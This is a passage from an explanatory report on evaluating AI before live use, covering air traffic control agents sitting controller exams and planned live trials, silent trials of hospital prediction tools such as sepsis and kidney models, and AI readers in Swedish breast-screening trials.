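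An exam consists of three half-hour runs. An instructor watches each run, grades four competencies on a four-point scale and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The exam has no fixed pass mark, so the assessor can excuse an isolated mistake but fail an agent for a repeated one. An agent passes only if all four competencies are satisfactory.

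The team checked whether instructors would grade a machine consistently. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by AI agents and some by human trainees. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This is well above chance, but low enough that one instructor's grade shouldn't decide the result, which is a good reason to have the assessor. The instructors were about as consistent on machines as on people.

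Carvell and colleagues report results for two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers and from training material. Falcon searches for efficient routes by repeatedly varying its plans and keeping the better ones. In the table, a pass means the assessor found the competency satisfactory.

| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
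|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Neither agent is a neural network trained on examples. The team has also built agents that learn by trial and error, but the results from the two tested here don't show whether a learned controller would pass.

### Why the agents failed

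Both agents kept the aircraft far enough apart, so they would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only losses of separation. But they failed on safety because they didn't ensure separation. Falcon's assessor found several situations in which only a further instruction, or luck, would have kept the aircraft safe. Hawk's assessor noted six failures of this kind and one unsafe instruction.

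Such a count would also have proved little, because 90 minutes without a loss of separation is compatible, by the rule of three, with a true rate of up to two an hour. Instructors can learn more from a short exam by judging technique, because they can mark down a risky habit before it causes a conflict.

NATS blames part of the January failure on a lack of computing power. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic services, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with an exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. Cannon considers its design sound, and he wanted to make the code faster and enter the agent again later in the year.

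He doesn't name the agent, and his explanation can't account for everything that went wrong. Hawk improved after its developers changed its rules so that it spotted conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner, which suggests its logic had been at fault. Whatever the cause, an agent that needs more time to plan well than the traffic allows isn't ready for the job.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as close to a pass. Hawk passed three of the four competencies but not safety, on which the whole job depends. If the August exam used the same three exercises as January's, some of the improvement may have come from the assessors' detailed reports on the first attempt. The exam is only the first stage of a controller's training, which takes about three years according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*.

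### The live trial planned for 2026

Karp and Iannotta, writing in the magazine *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025, described the next step. In 2026 an agent would receive the same live information as the controllers at Swanwick, in southern England, and instruct simulated aircraft in the twin. The researchers would then compare its performance with the controllers'. Flight data would leave the operations room through a one-way link, so nothing from the experiment could get back in.

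In an earlier rehearsal with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London, while human controllers directed traffic in the sector above it and commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results promising. The controllers also found faults in the twin, such as aircraft entering from unrealistic places.

It is unclear whether the live trial has taken place, and no public report of a result had come to light by early October 2026. In January, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim. They had recently gained access to the live data but were still developing the twin's ability to use it. NATS's March update on the project, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), covers two awards and doesn't mention a trial. Cannon had said the project would end in 2026.

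Live data bring problems that don't arise with recordings, so Keane and colleagues want the twin to warn when the feed falls behind and to alert the agent when traffic goes outside the conditions in which the predictions are reliable. In a future system that controlled real aircraft, such an alert could automatically reduce the agent's autonomy by making it hand control back.

The partners have not published criteria for moving from the live trial to real traffic, and they don't expect to do so soon. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that regulating an autonomous controller would rightly take a very long time. It planned to follow the trial by looking at more modest uses, such as advising human controllers. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform derived from the twin to assess human applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026).

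### How Mallard chooses and checks an instruction

A newer agent, Mallard, has a way of dealing with the fault that failed Hawk and Falcon. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it to simulate the consequences of every instruction before sending it. Every few seconds it goes through this cycle:

1. It makes an efficient plan for each aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes, ignoring other traffic.
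2. It simulates all the plans together for up to an hour ahead. It varies the wind and the pilots' reaction times, and checks what would happen if radio contact failed and every aircraft spent 15 minutes without new instructions.
3. It takes the earliest conflict, classifies it by the two aircraft's directions, speeds and changes of height, and finds the part of each plan that caused it.
4. It tries solutions from a ranked list drawn up with controllers. For two aircraft meeting head-on, the first choice is to move both sideways into parallel lanes. Later choices include a descent or a climb.
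5. It simulates the whole sector again, since the solution may have created a new conflict. It can add up to three solutions in a row, and if conflicts remain, it goes back and tries the next one on the list.
6. It accepts the first plan that is safe for everyone, even if a shorter route exists, and sends each instruction when its condition is met, for example once two aircraft are more than 5 miles apart.

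The radio-failure check is close to what the instructors mean by ensuring separation. The list of solutions also makes Mallard's choices easy to explain, because a controller can see which conflict it found and which standard solution it picked.

Mallard can search quickly because it works only in airspace with fixed lanes, which satellite navigation makes possible. The outer lanes are 7 nautical miles apart and aircraft must stay within 1 mile of their lane, so two aircraft in those lanes are at least 5 miles apart even if both drift inwards. Human controllers would have to take over when bad weather requires aircraft to leave the lanes.

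If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests. In real use, the handover would also be difficult for the controller, who would take over especially hard traffic after mostly watching.

A live trial of Mallard would have another weakness, because the twin would both check Mallard's plans and simulate their results. If the twin overestimated how fast heavy aircraft climb, Mallard would approve an unsafe climb and the trial would show it succeeding. So far Mallard has handled a small number of simple exercises and has not yet taken the full exam. Controllers who went through its logic found it broadly familiar.

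### What regulators would have to approve

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with people as a team, and Level 3 systems are advanced automation that runs with partial supervision or none. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3, because the agents can choose and carry out actions but a person keeps some power to override them.

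The level depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Mallard's developers propose a display on which a controller reviews each instruction before it goes out, which would put the same software nearer to Level 1. An agent that ran a sector by itself would need approval at Level 3. EASA's detailed 2024 guidance on machine learning does not go beyond Level 2.

In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation. Comments closed in February 2026, and the proposals aren't binding unless the agency adopts them. Even then, they wouldn't automatically apply to Bluebird, because the Civil Aviation Authority regulates air traffic control in Britain. Keane and colleagues expect the Authority's guidance to resemble EASA's. In January 2026 Pepper and colleagues could find no detailed published standards for machine learning or digital twins in air traffic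 management. They also thought it unclear whether a regulator should approve an agent and its digital twin separately or together.

One principle of the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is to start with low-risk uses and rely on that experience when considering riskier ones. The roadmap also distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, since a system that keeps changing is harder to approve on its past record. It describes how the agency plans to develop its methods and does not set requirements that an AI controller could meet today.

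The FAA began using a less ambitious tool, SMART, around Washington in September 2026. It predicts congestion and weather and suggests changes to routes and schedules. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that staff are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it, and that the FAA plans to gradually extend the tool nationwide. SMART would count as assistance on EASA's scale, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

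KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of the three airports involved, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as guinea pigs. He called SMART an unproven AI air traffic control system, which overstates what it does. But a poor routing plan can send too many aircraft into one sector, so it is reasonable to ask what results the FAA must see around Washington before it expands SMART. The agency has said that it will add functions as it tests the platform, trains employees and assesses the results, but it has not stated a measure or threshold that SMART must meet first.

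## Silent trials of prediction tools in hospitals

Hospitals use AI to predict which patients will become dangerously ill or need an operation. Staff see each prediction as a score or an alert and decide what to do. Some hospitals first test the predictions in a silent trial, the medical version of shadow mode, before showing them to staff.

Shadow mode suits prediction tools better than air traffic agents. When a Bluebird agent and a controller disagree, pilots follow the controller, so nobody learns where the agent's instruction would have led. A prediction tool gives no instructions, so if it predicts that a child will need kidney surgery, the hospital can wait and see whether the child has it. But doctors keep treating patients during the trial, and their treatment can change the predicted outcome.

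### How a hospital runs a silent trial

The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group, is writing guidance on silent trials. The group introduced itself in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article by McCradden and colleagues, which is the source of the definition of a silent trial in section 1. A test on exported records doesn't meet that definition, because it bypasses the hospital's working systems. A pilot in which doctors see the predictions but promise to ignore them doesn't meet it either, because the predictions could still affect patients' care.

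The project team first connects the model to the live records or scanners, so that each patient's data arrive when they would in real use. If the laboratory takes two hours to return a blood test result, predictions made in those two hours can't use it. The predictions go into a file that the treating doctors and nurses can't open, and patients receive their usual care.

The length of a silent trial depends on how often the predicted event happens. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, in 3.3% of 227,091 visits and admissions at four American health systems. At that rate, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients to collect 100 cases. The hospital may also have to wait after the last prediction, because some outcomes take months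 to appear.

The team then collects the outcomes and compares them with the predictions, for all patients together and for groups such as men and women, because a model can do well on average and still perform poorly for one group. Finally, the hospital decides whether to launch the tool, fix it and run another trial, or drop it. McCradden and colleagues also recommend using the trial to choose the score at which the tool should raise an alert, to test how it fits into staff's work, and to involve patients.

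### A kidney model that flagged every child

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, known as SickKids, developed a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases clear up by themselves, while others need surgery. Doctors usually follow these children with an ultrasound scan every three to six months for several years. Some also have a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. The hospital hoped the model could identify from an early scan the obstructed kidneys that would need surgery, sparing other children some of these tests.

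The developers trained a neural network on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. The model used two still images of each kidney to estimate the probability of obstruction. During the silent trial, from August to December 2020, doctors treated children as usual without seeing the predictions. A separate research team ran the model on the scans from each clinic visit and later recorded which children the doctors chose to operate on.

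Three of the measures that *The silent trial* reports appear in the table below. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to an unobstructed one. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that it flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it leaves alone. The team set the alert threshold to catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys, because it considered a missed obstruction especially harmful. These are the results for the version that uses only images:

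| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Development, on scans kept out of training | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after the repair | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial the model flagged all 523 scans, including the 387 of unobstructed kidneys. Its perfect sensitivity was therefore worthless.

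The team considered three possible explanations. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same cropping and adjustment. The researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. They then noticed that the training images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.84. Adding age and side after the conversion made almost no difference.

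A test on the hospital's stored images would have missed this fault, because those images all had the old format. The team could not use the first silent trial to confirm the repair, because it had tried several changes on that trial's scans and kept the one that worked. The team therefore retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial on 711 more scans.

In the second trial, the model's AUROC was 0.92, slightly higher than in development, but its specificity was lower. At the chosen threshold it would have flagged about 380 scans, about 300 of them wrongly, so a flag would be a poor reason to operate. The model missed only about one obstructed scan in 75, so it could still help to identify children who can safely skip invasive tests.

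The results by patient group are limited evidence of the model's safety. The Toronto team cited sensitivity above 90% for both sexes as support, but the second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. The model detected all six, which is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true sensitivity as low as 61%. The scans also weren't independent, because many came from repeat visits by the same children.

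The team also found that a first-time user could get a prediction in less than a minute. Most of the 44 families it surveyed wanted above all to know whether their child would need surgery, which the model tries to predict. The hospital treats the silent trial as the second of three stages, before a clinical trial in which the model influences care. Moving the model back to development after the first silent trial did not harm patients, because no doctor had come to rely on it.

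### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test. They found that the model was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, and that its scores didn't match the actual frequency of sepsis. Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good.

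Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order gives her little new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, which combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the new version is trained to predict sepsis as defined by an international consensus of clinicians. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

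Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that had switched to the new version. The new version sent the alerts, while the old one ran in shadow mode, calculating scores that nobody saw. This let the researchers compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at all four systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

The results still varied a good deal between hospitals. For the table, the researchers set each threshold so that the new model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

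| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital therefore needs to choose its threshold using data from its own patients, and a silent trial lets it do so before staff receive any alerts. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC in the table, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than of Oregon's. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, so even a low rate of false alarms produced many false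 alarms for each real case.

The percentages also leave out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless the patient's blood count is available, so the Michigan analysis excluded the 30% of sepsis cases that began before the model could give a usable score.

Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently but couldn't because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. If the hospitals had tested the first version before launch, they could have kept it silent for as long as they needed.

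### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina ran its sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, silently first. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built the tool for its emergency department. An earlier alert system had worn staff out with alarms without improving results, so the designers wanted to limit the number of alerts as well as make them accurate.

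Sepsis Watch updates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour and checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets the criteria for it. During a three-month silent period, the team corrected differences in the format of the live data and tested the whole system. It also agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour, which it considered ideal for a single nurse. In practice, about 7 patients a day were at high risk, and about 14 others met the criteria for sepsis.

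To check the threshold, senior clinicians reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, by which time they could see what had happened to the patients. Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. If half of those alerts had been right, the true share among all alerts could have been anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The clinicians also couldn't identify patients the model had missed by reviewing only those it had flagged. Sendak and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 alerts were right, or any accuracy figure that Sepsis Watch had to reach before launch.

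Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched the list of patients on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about everyone who had sepsis or was at high risk. Patients went onto the treatment list only after the doctor reviewed the case and agreed. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers received weekly reports and had to approve changes. In June 2019 the hospital group extended the tool to the emergency departments of two community hospitals.

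Sendak and colleagues don't show that patients did better after the hospital launched Sepsis Watch. The hospital planned to compare results before and after the launch but left that analysis for a later paper. Before the launch, 62% of sepsis patients in the emergency department got antibiotics within three hours and 8.9% died in hospital. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, cites the 62% figure as part of an improvement, although it describes care before the launch.

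### What published silent trials measure

The Toronto and Duke teams looked at more than accuracy, which is unusual. Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Nature Health*. They found 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025, of which 75 described a silent trial that met their criteria, according to the preprint of *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*.

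Nearly all of these articles reported technical measures such as the AUROC or the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians found in the same patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The reviewers also found relatively little about how people would use the tool or whether anyone had consulted staff and patients. They found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial, and the articles used different names for one.

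These gaps matter because a hospital can't decide whether to launch a tool from its AUROC alone. The AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so a ward can't use it to predict how many alerts it will get. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful. McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and co-authored the review, wants silent trials to become mandatory when hospitals adopt AI tools. But this requirement would do little good if hospitals could meet it by reporting only an AUROC.

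The 75 trials probably also give too favourable a picture, because a team that drops a model after a bad silent trial has less reason to publish. The Toronto team published its failure, but only after finding and fixing the cause.

### When treatment changes the outcome

In a hospital, treatment may remove the evidence that a model's warning was correct, so reviewers can't always decide who was right by looking at the case again, as the senior claims handler could in section 1's refund example. In an invented example, a silent model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors unaware of the flags notice 15 of the 40 and give antibiotics early enough to prevent organ damage. The records then show 25 correct warnings and 75 false ones, although 40 were correct when the model made them.

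A second problem can arise when the definition of the outcome depends on what staff did. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ damage and staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A warning about a patient whose infection the doctors never recognised or treated would therefore count as false, even though an alert would have been most useful for that patient.

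The kidney model has a similar weakness. Its developers defined an obstructed kidney as one on which surgeons operated, but surgeons' judgements and families' wishes vary. A model that learned to predict surgeons' decisions would score well even where those decisions were wrong.

A hospital can reduce these errors by having independent clinicians read the notes of flagged patients and judge whether treatment prevented the predicted event, though this takes time and some guesswork. Researchers can also test whether the model identifies patients before doctors suspect a problem. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so its performance did not depend only on signs of the doctors' suspicions.

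After launch, the alerts change the outcomes. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* points out that a model can seem to get worse while working as well as before. If staff prevented sepsis in every patient the tool flagged, all its alerts would look false. But an alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the sepsis rate stayed the same after the new version arrived and the hospitals were already using alerts from the old one.

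A silent trial is the best time to measure accuracy because the alerts don't influence patients' outcomes, although ordinary treatment still does.

### How staff respond to alerts

An alert helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, which nobody can do in a silent trial. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues studied a sepsis model in live use in two emergency departments (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). Nurses reported passing on their concern to a doctor or other prescriber in only about 55% of cases. When they did, patients got antibiotics sooner.

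Even so, in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received the recommended care rose by 5 points. The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. A silent trial could have estimated how many patients the model would flag correctly, but it couldn't have predicted the 55%.

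Duke also learned how its staff would work with the tool only after launch. At first the nurse with the tablet phoned a senior nurse, who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. This didn't work well enough, so the hospital told the nurse with the tablet to call the bedside nurse directly. Nurses began using a standard paper form alongside the application. The developers didn't try to replace the form, but the next version of the application allowed longer comments and showed which tests and treatments staff had already ordered.

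Evidence about how staff respond to prediction tools is scarce, even for tools already in use. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, 32 of which reported only technical performance. Four recorded how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. Those rates are hard to judge without knowing which alerts were wrong. An override rate of 38% may mean that doctors are ignoring good advice or that they are catching the tool's mistakes, and a doctor who overrides no alerts may be showing automation bias, which the next section examines in breast screening.

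*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as a safer step before expensive trials that compare patients treated with and without the tool.

### Staying silent about a patient in danger

A silent trial will sometimes produce a correct warning that nobody passes on, which could matter a great deal in sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, the new Epic model's correct warnings typically came between 2 and 10 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis. If the model had been silent, some patients whom an alert could have saved might have died.

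Silent trials make sense because nobody knows beforehand whether a tool's warnings do more good than harm. If the Toronto doctors had acted on the first version of the kidney model, they might have sent healthy infants for tests with catheters and radioactive tracers. False sepsis alerts can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and they take nurses away from other patients. Patients in a silent trial get the care they would have received without the tool.

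This argument is strong at the start of a trial, but it weakens as evidence builds up. After several months of good results, the team has grounds to believe that the alerts would help, and it needs a better reason to keep them hidden than wanting more precise figures. Researchers running drug trials often handle the same problem by setting rules in advance for stopping early, and a silent trial could have a similar rule.

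It also matters who sees the predictions. If they are stored unread, no one knowingly leaves a patient in danger, although the hospital has chosen to keep the predictions from staff. Once a clinician sees that a patient is deteriorating, staying silent to protect the trial data is hard to defend. Senior clinicians at Duke could view the system during the silent period and had instructions from the project to contact the treating team if a patient needed immediate action.

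That rule seems right. It makes the trial slightly less silent, and the researchers have to record each intervention and analyse those patients separately. But few patients will need an intervention, so the effect on the data is small. The rule also bases the decision to intervene on a clinician's judgement of the patient rather than on an unproven score.

Hospitals can test a tool that already looks promising by introducing it at different times and using the centres still waiting as the comparison. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes such a trial of a tool that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays at 13 centres in Brazil's public health system. Every centre eventually gets the tool, but some researchers object that patients at the later centres wait for something that probably helps. The trial's designers reply that staggered access is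 easier to defend than withholding the tool from half the centres.

### Whether patients should be asked

Ethics boards at the four American health systems let Wong and colleagues use patients' records without consent because the research carried minimal risk. The same reasoning applies even more easily to a silent trial, where the model has no effect on care. Requiring consent could also bias the results, because patients with severe sepsis may be too ill to give it, and excluding them would remove the cases that matter most.

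The main objection is that patients have an interest in how a hospital uses their data, even if their treatment stays the same. They may not expect the hospital to test software on their records, particularly if a company will later sell it. In the Toronto survey, 68% of the families supported using AI in their child's care. Those who didn't worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The survey was small, and its questions were about AI in actual care, where parents have more at stake than in a silent trial.

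A hospital could reasonably skip individual consent and still tell patients, through notices and its website, which tools it is testing and who receives the data. It could also let them opt out. The argument for skipping consent no longer applies once staff start to see the predictions, because the tool can then affect treatment.

### Who watches the tool after launch

A good silent trial describes the model and the patients at the time of the trial. Scanners, staff and patients change afterwards, as the Toronto team found when a new file format disabled its model. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none that described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review, so the claim is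 difficult to check. Even if it is accurate, the hospitals may have oversight that the studies didn't describe.

Duke has shown that such oversight is possible. Its committee tracked the number of alerts and how quickly patients received each part of their treatment, and the developers built a separate page to track changes in the model's inputs and outputs. These measures could reveal a broken data connection or a sudden increase in alerts, but not whether Sepsis Watch was saving lives.

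Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, separate three tasks: monitoring the model's technical performance, checking whether patients still seem to benefit, and running trials that can establish whether the tool caused the benefit. They propose a procedure for deciding when a worrying result in routine monitoring should lead to a new trial, but hospitals would still have to choose the thresholds. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measurements should trigger action as an open research question.

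## AI as a reader of breast-screening images

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, check each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) for signs of cancer. Some breast-screening programmes now leave part of this reading to AI, whereas the prediction tools in the last section gave hospital staff an extra warning and changed their jobs little. The programmes have handed over the reading in steps, which two large Swedish trials tested.

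### Double reading

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram about every two years. Two radiologists read each one, a practice called *double reading*. If both think it looks normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to *recall* her for more scans and possibly a biopsy. In the Australian state of New South Wales, a third radiologist decides when the first two disagree.

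European guidelines recommend double reading so that programmes miss fewer cancers. But *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists for it.

The two readings aren't always independent. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the second radiologist can see what the first decided, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital, in the same city, neither radiologist sees the other's decision. Independent reading makes it easy to introduce AI, because a hospital can add it as a third reader, or replace one of the two radiologists with it, without changing how the remaining readers work.

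### From stored images to live screening

Researchers first tested AI on old mammograms. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study that used images from 547 Swedish women with cancer and 6,817 without. The study simulated a system in which no radiologist would read the images with the lowest AI scores, while women with the highest scores would get extra examinations even if two radiologists had found nothing. The researchers concluded that AI might halve radiologists' work and catch many of the cancers radiologists had missed.

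Testing an AI on old images can't show how its findings would have changed a patient's care. If the AI marks a spot that both radiologists passed as normal, nobody discussed or biopsied that spot at the time. Researchers can only check whether a cancer appears in later records, and they can't tell whether radiologists would have taken the AI's mark seriously.

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio Sankt Göran, a commercial AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women alongside two radiologists during live screening from April 2021 to June 2022. The trial excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated the system for them. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

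None of the three readers saw the others' decisions. If any of them flagged a case, it went to the usual discussion, where the two radiologists could also see the AI's score and marks. The hospital acted on the AI's flags but not on its all-clears, so this was not quite shadow mode. The AI could cause an unnecessary recall, but it could cause a missed cancer only if the two radiologists dismissed a colleague's suspicion because of a low AI score.

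Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

| Readers | Cases sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

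The AI and at least one radiologist flagged 227 of the 269 cancers. Only radiologists flagged another 23, and only the AI flagged the remaining 19. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would gain those 19 and lose the 8 that only the second radiologist flagged, raising the number of cancers detected from 250 to 261.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a reading experiment, also suggests that people and AI miss different cancers. At least one human first reader missed 15 of the 95 cancers, and the AI missed 8. This comparison is biased towards the AI, because several people read each woman's images and a cancer counted as missed if any one of them missed it. But four of the 15 cancers appeared as uneven or unusually dense tissue, and the AI missed no cancers of that kind.

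The Stockholm team decided in advance that one radiologist with the AI would pass if they found no more than 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists. That margin is about the gap between the most and least sensitive quarters of Swedish radiologists. It was lenient, since a 15% loss would have meant about 38 missed cancers, but the result was well within it. The 95% confidence interval ran from no change to a 9% gain in cancers found.

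The AI flagged more cases than the radiologist it would replace, yet fewer women were recalled, because the two radiologists in the discussion dismissed most of the extra cases. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that they were sceptical of cases only the AI had flagged because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. If so, the trial underestimated the AI. The trial also couldn't show how these discussions would go when only one radiologist and the AI had read the images.

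In the GEMINI study in Scotland, AI had an even narrower role. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that human readers first made their decision without seeing the AI's. If they decided against a recall but the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers reviewed the case again. This can find extra cancers, but it adds to the radiologists' work.

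### Replacing one of the two readers

Capio Sankt Göran replaced one radiologist with the AI in June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023), the medical university whose researchers took part in the trial. This was three months before the results were published, and before the team could finish its planned follow-up for cancers diagnosed within 23 months of screening.

According to Nicholls in *One AI, one radiologist*, Karin Dembrower, the trial's lead author and the department's head physician, later told a conference that the hospital had recalled 26% fewer women than before, with 12.2% more cancers found and 13% fewer false positives. She also said its radiologists no longer had to work evenings and weekends to clear the queue.

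These figures are encouraging, but they come from a talk, and because they compare two periods, changes in staff or patients could explain some of the difference. They are also not quite consistent. If recalls fell by 26% while the number of cancers rose, recalls of women without cancer must have fallen by more than 26%, so the 13% must refer to something else, perhaps unnecessary biopsies.

New South Wales's screening programme, BreastScreen NSW, expanded its use of AI more gradually. Rough (2026), in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*, reports that the programme began with selected images from women aged 50 to 59 having their first screening. After callbacks fell by 20%, it decided to replace one radiologist with software for all first-time screenings. Fewer callbacks are an improvement only if the programme still finds as many cancers, because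 a system that missed cancers would also reduce callbacks.

Britain wants a larger trial first. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, says the trial, called EDITH, will include 700,000 women at 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

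### Letting the AI decide which images need two readers

A second Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), instead used AI software called Transpara to determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

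Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the images at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For the riskiest 1%, the radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They saw the score from the start. On images scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to reveal the marks only after looking for themselves.

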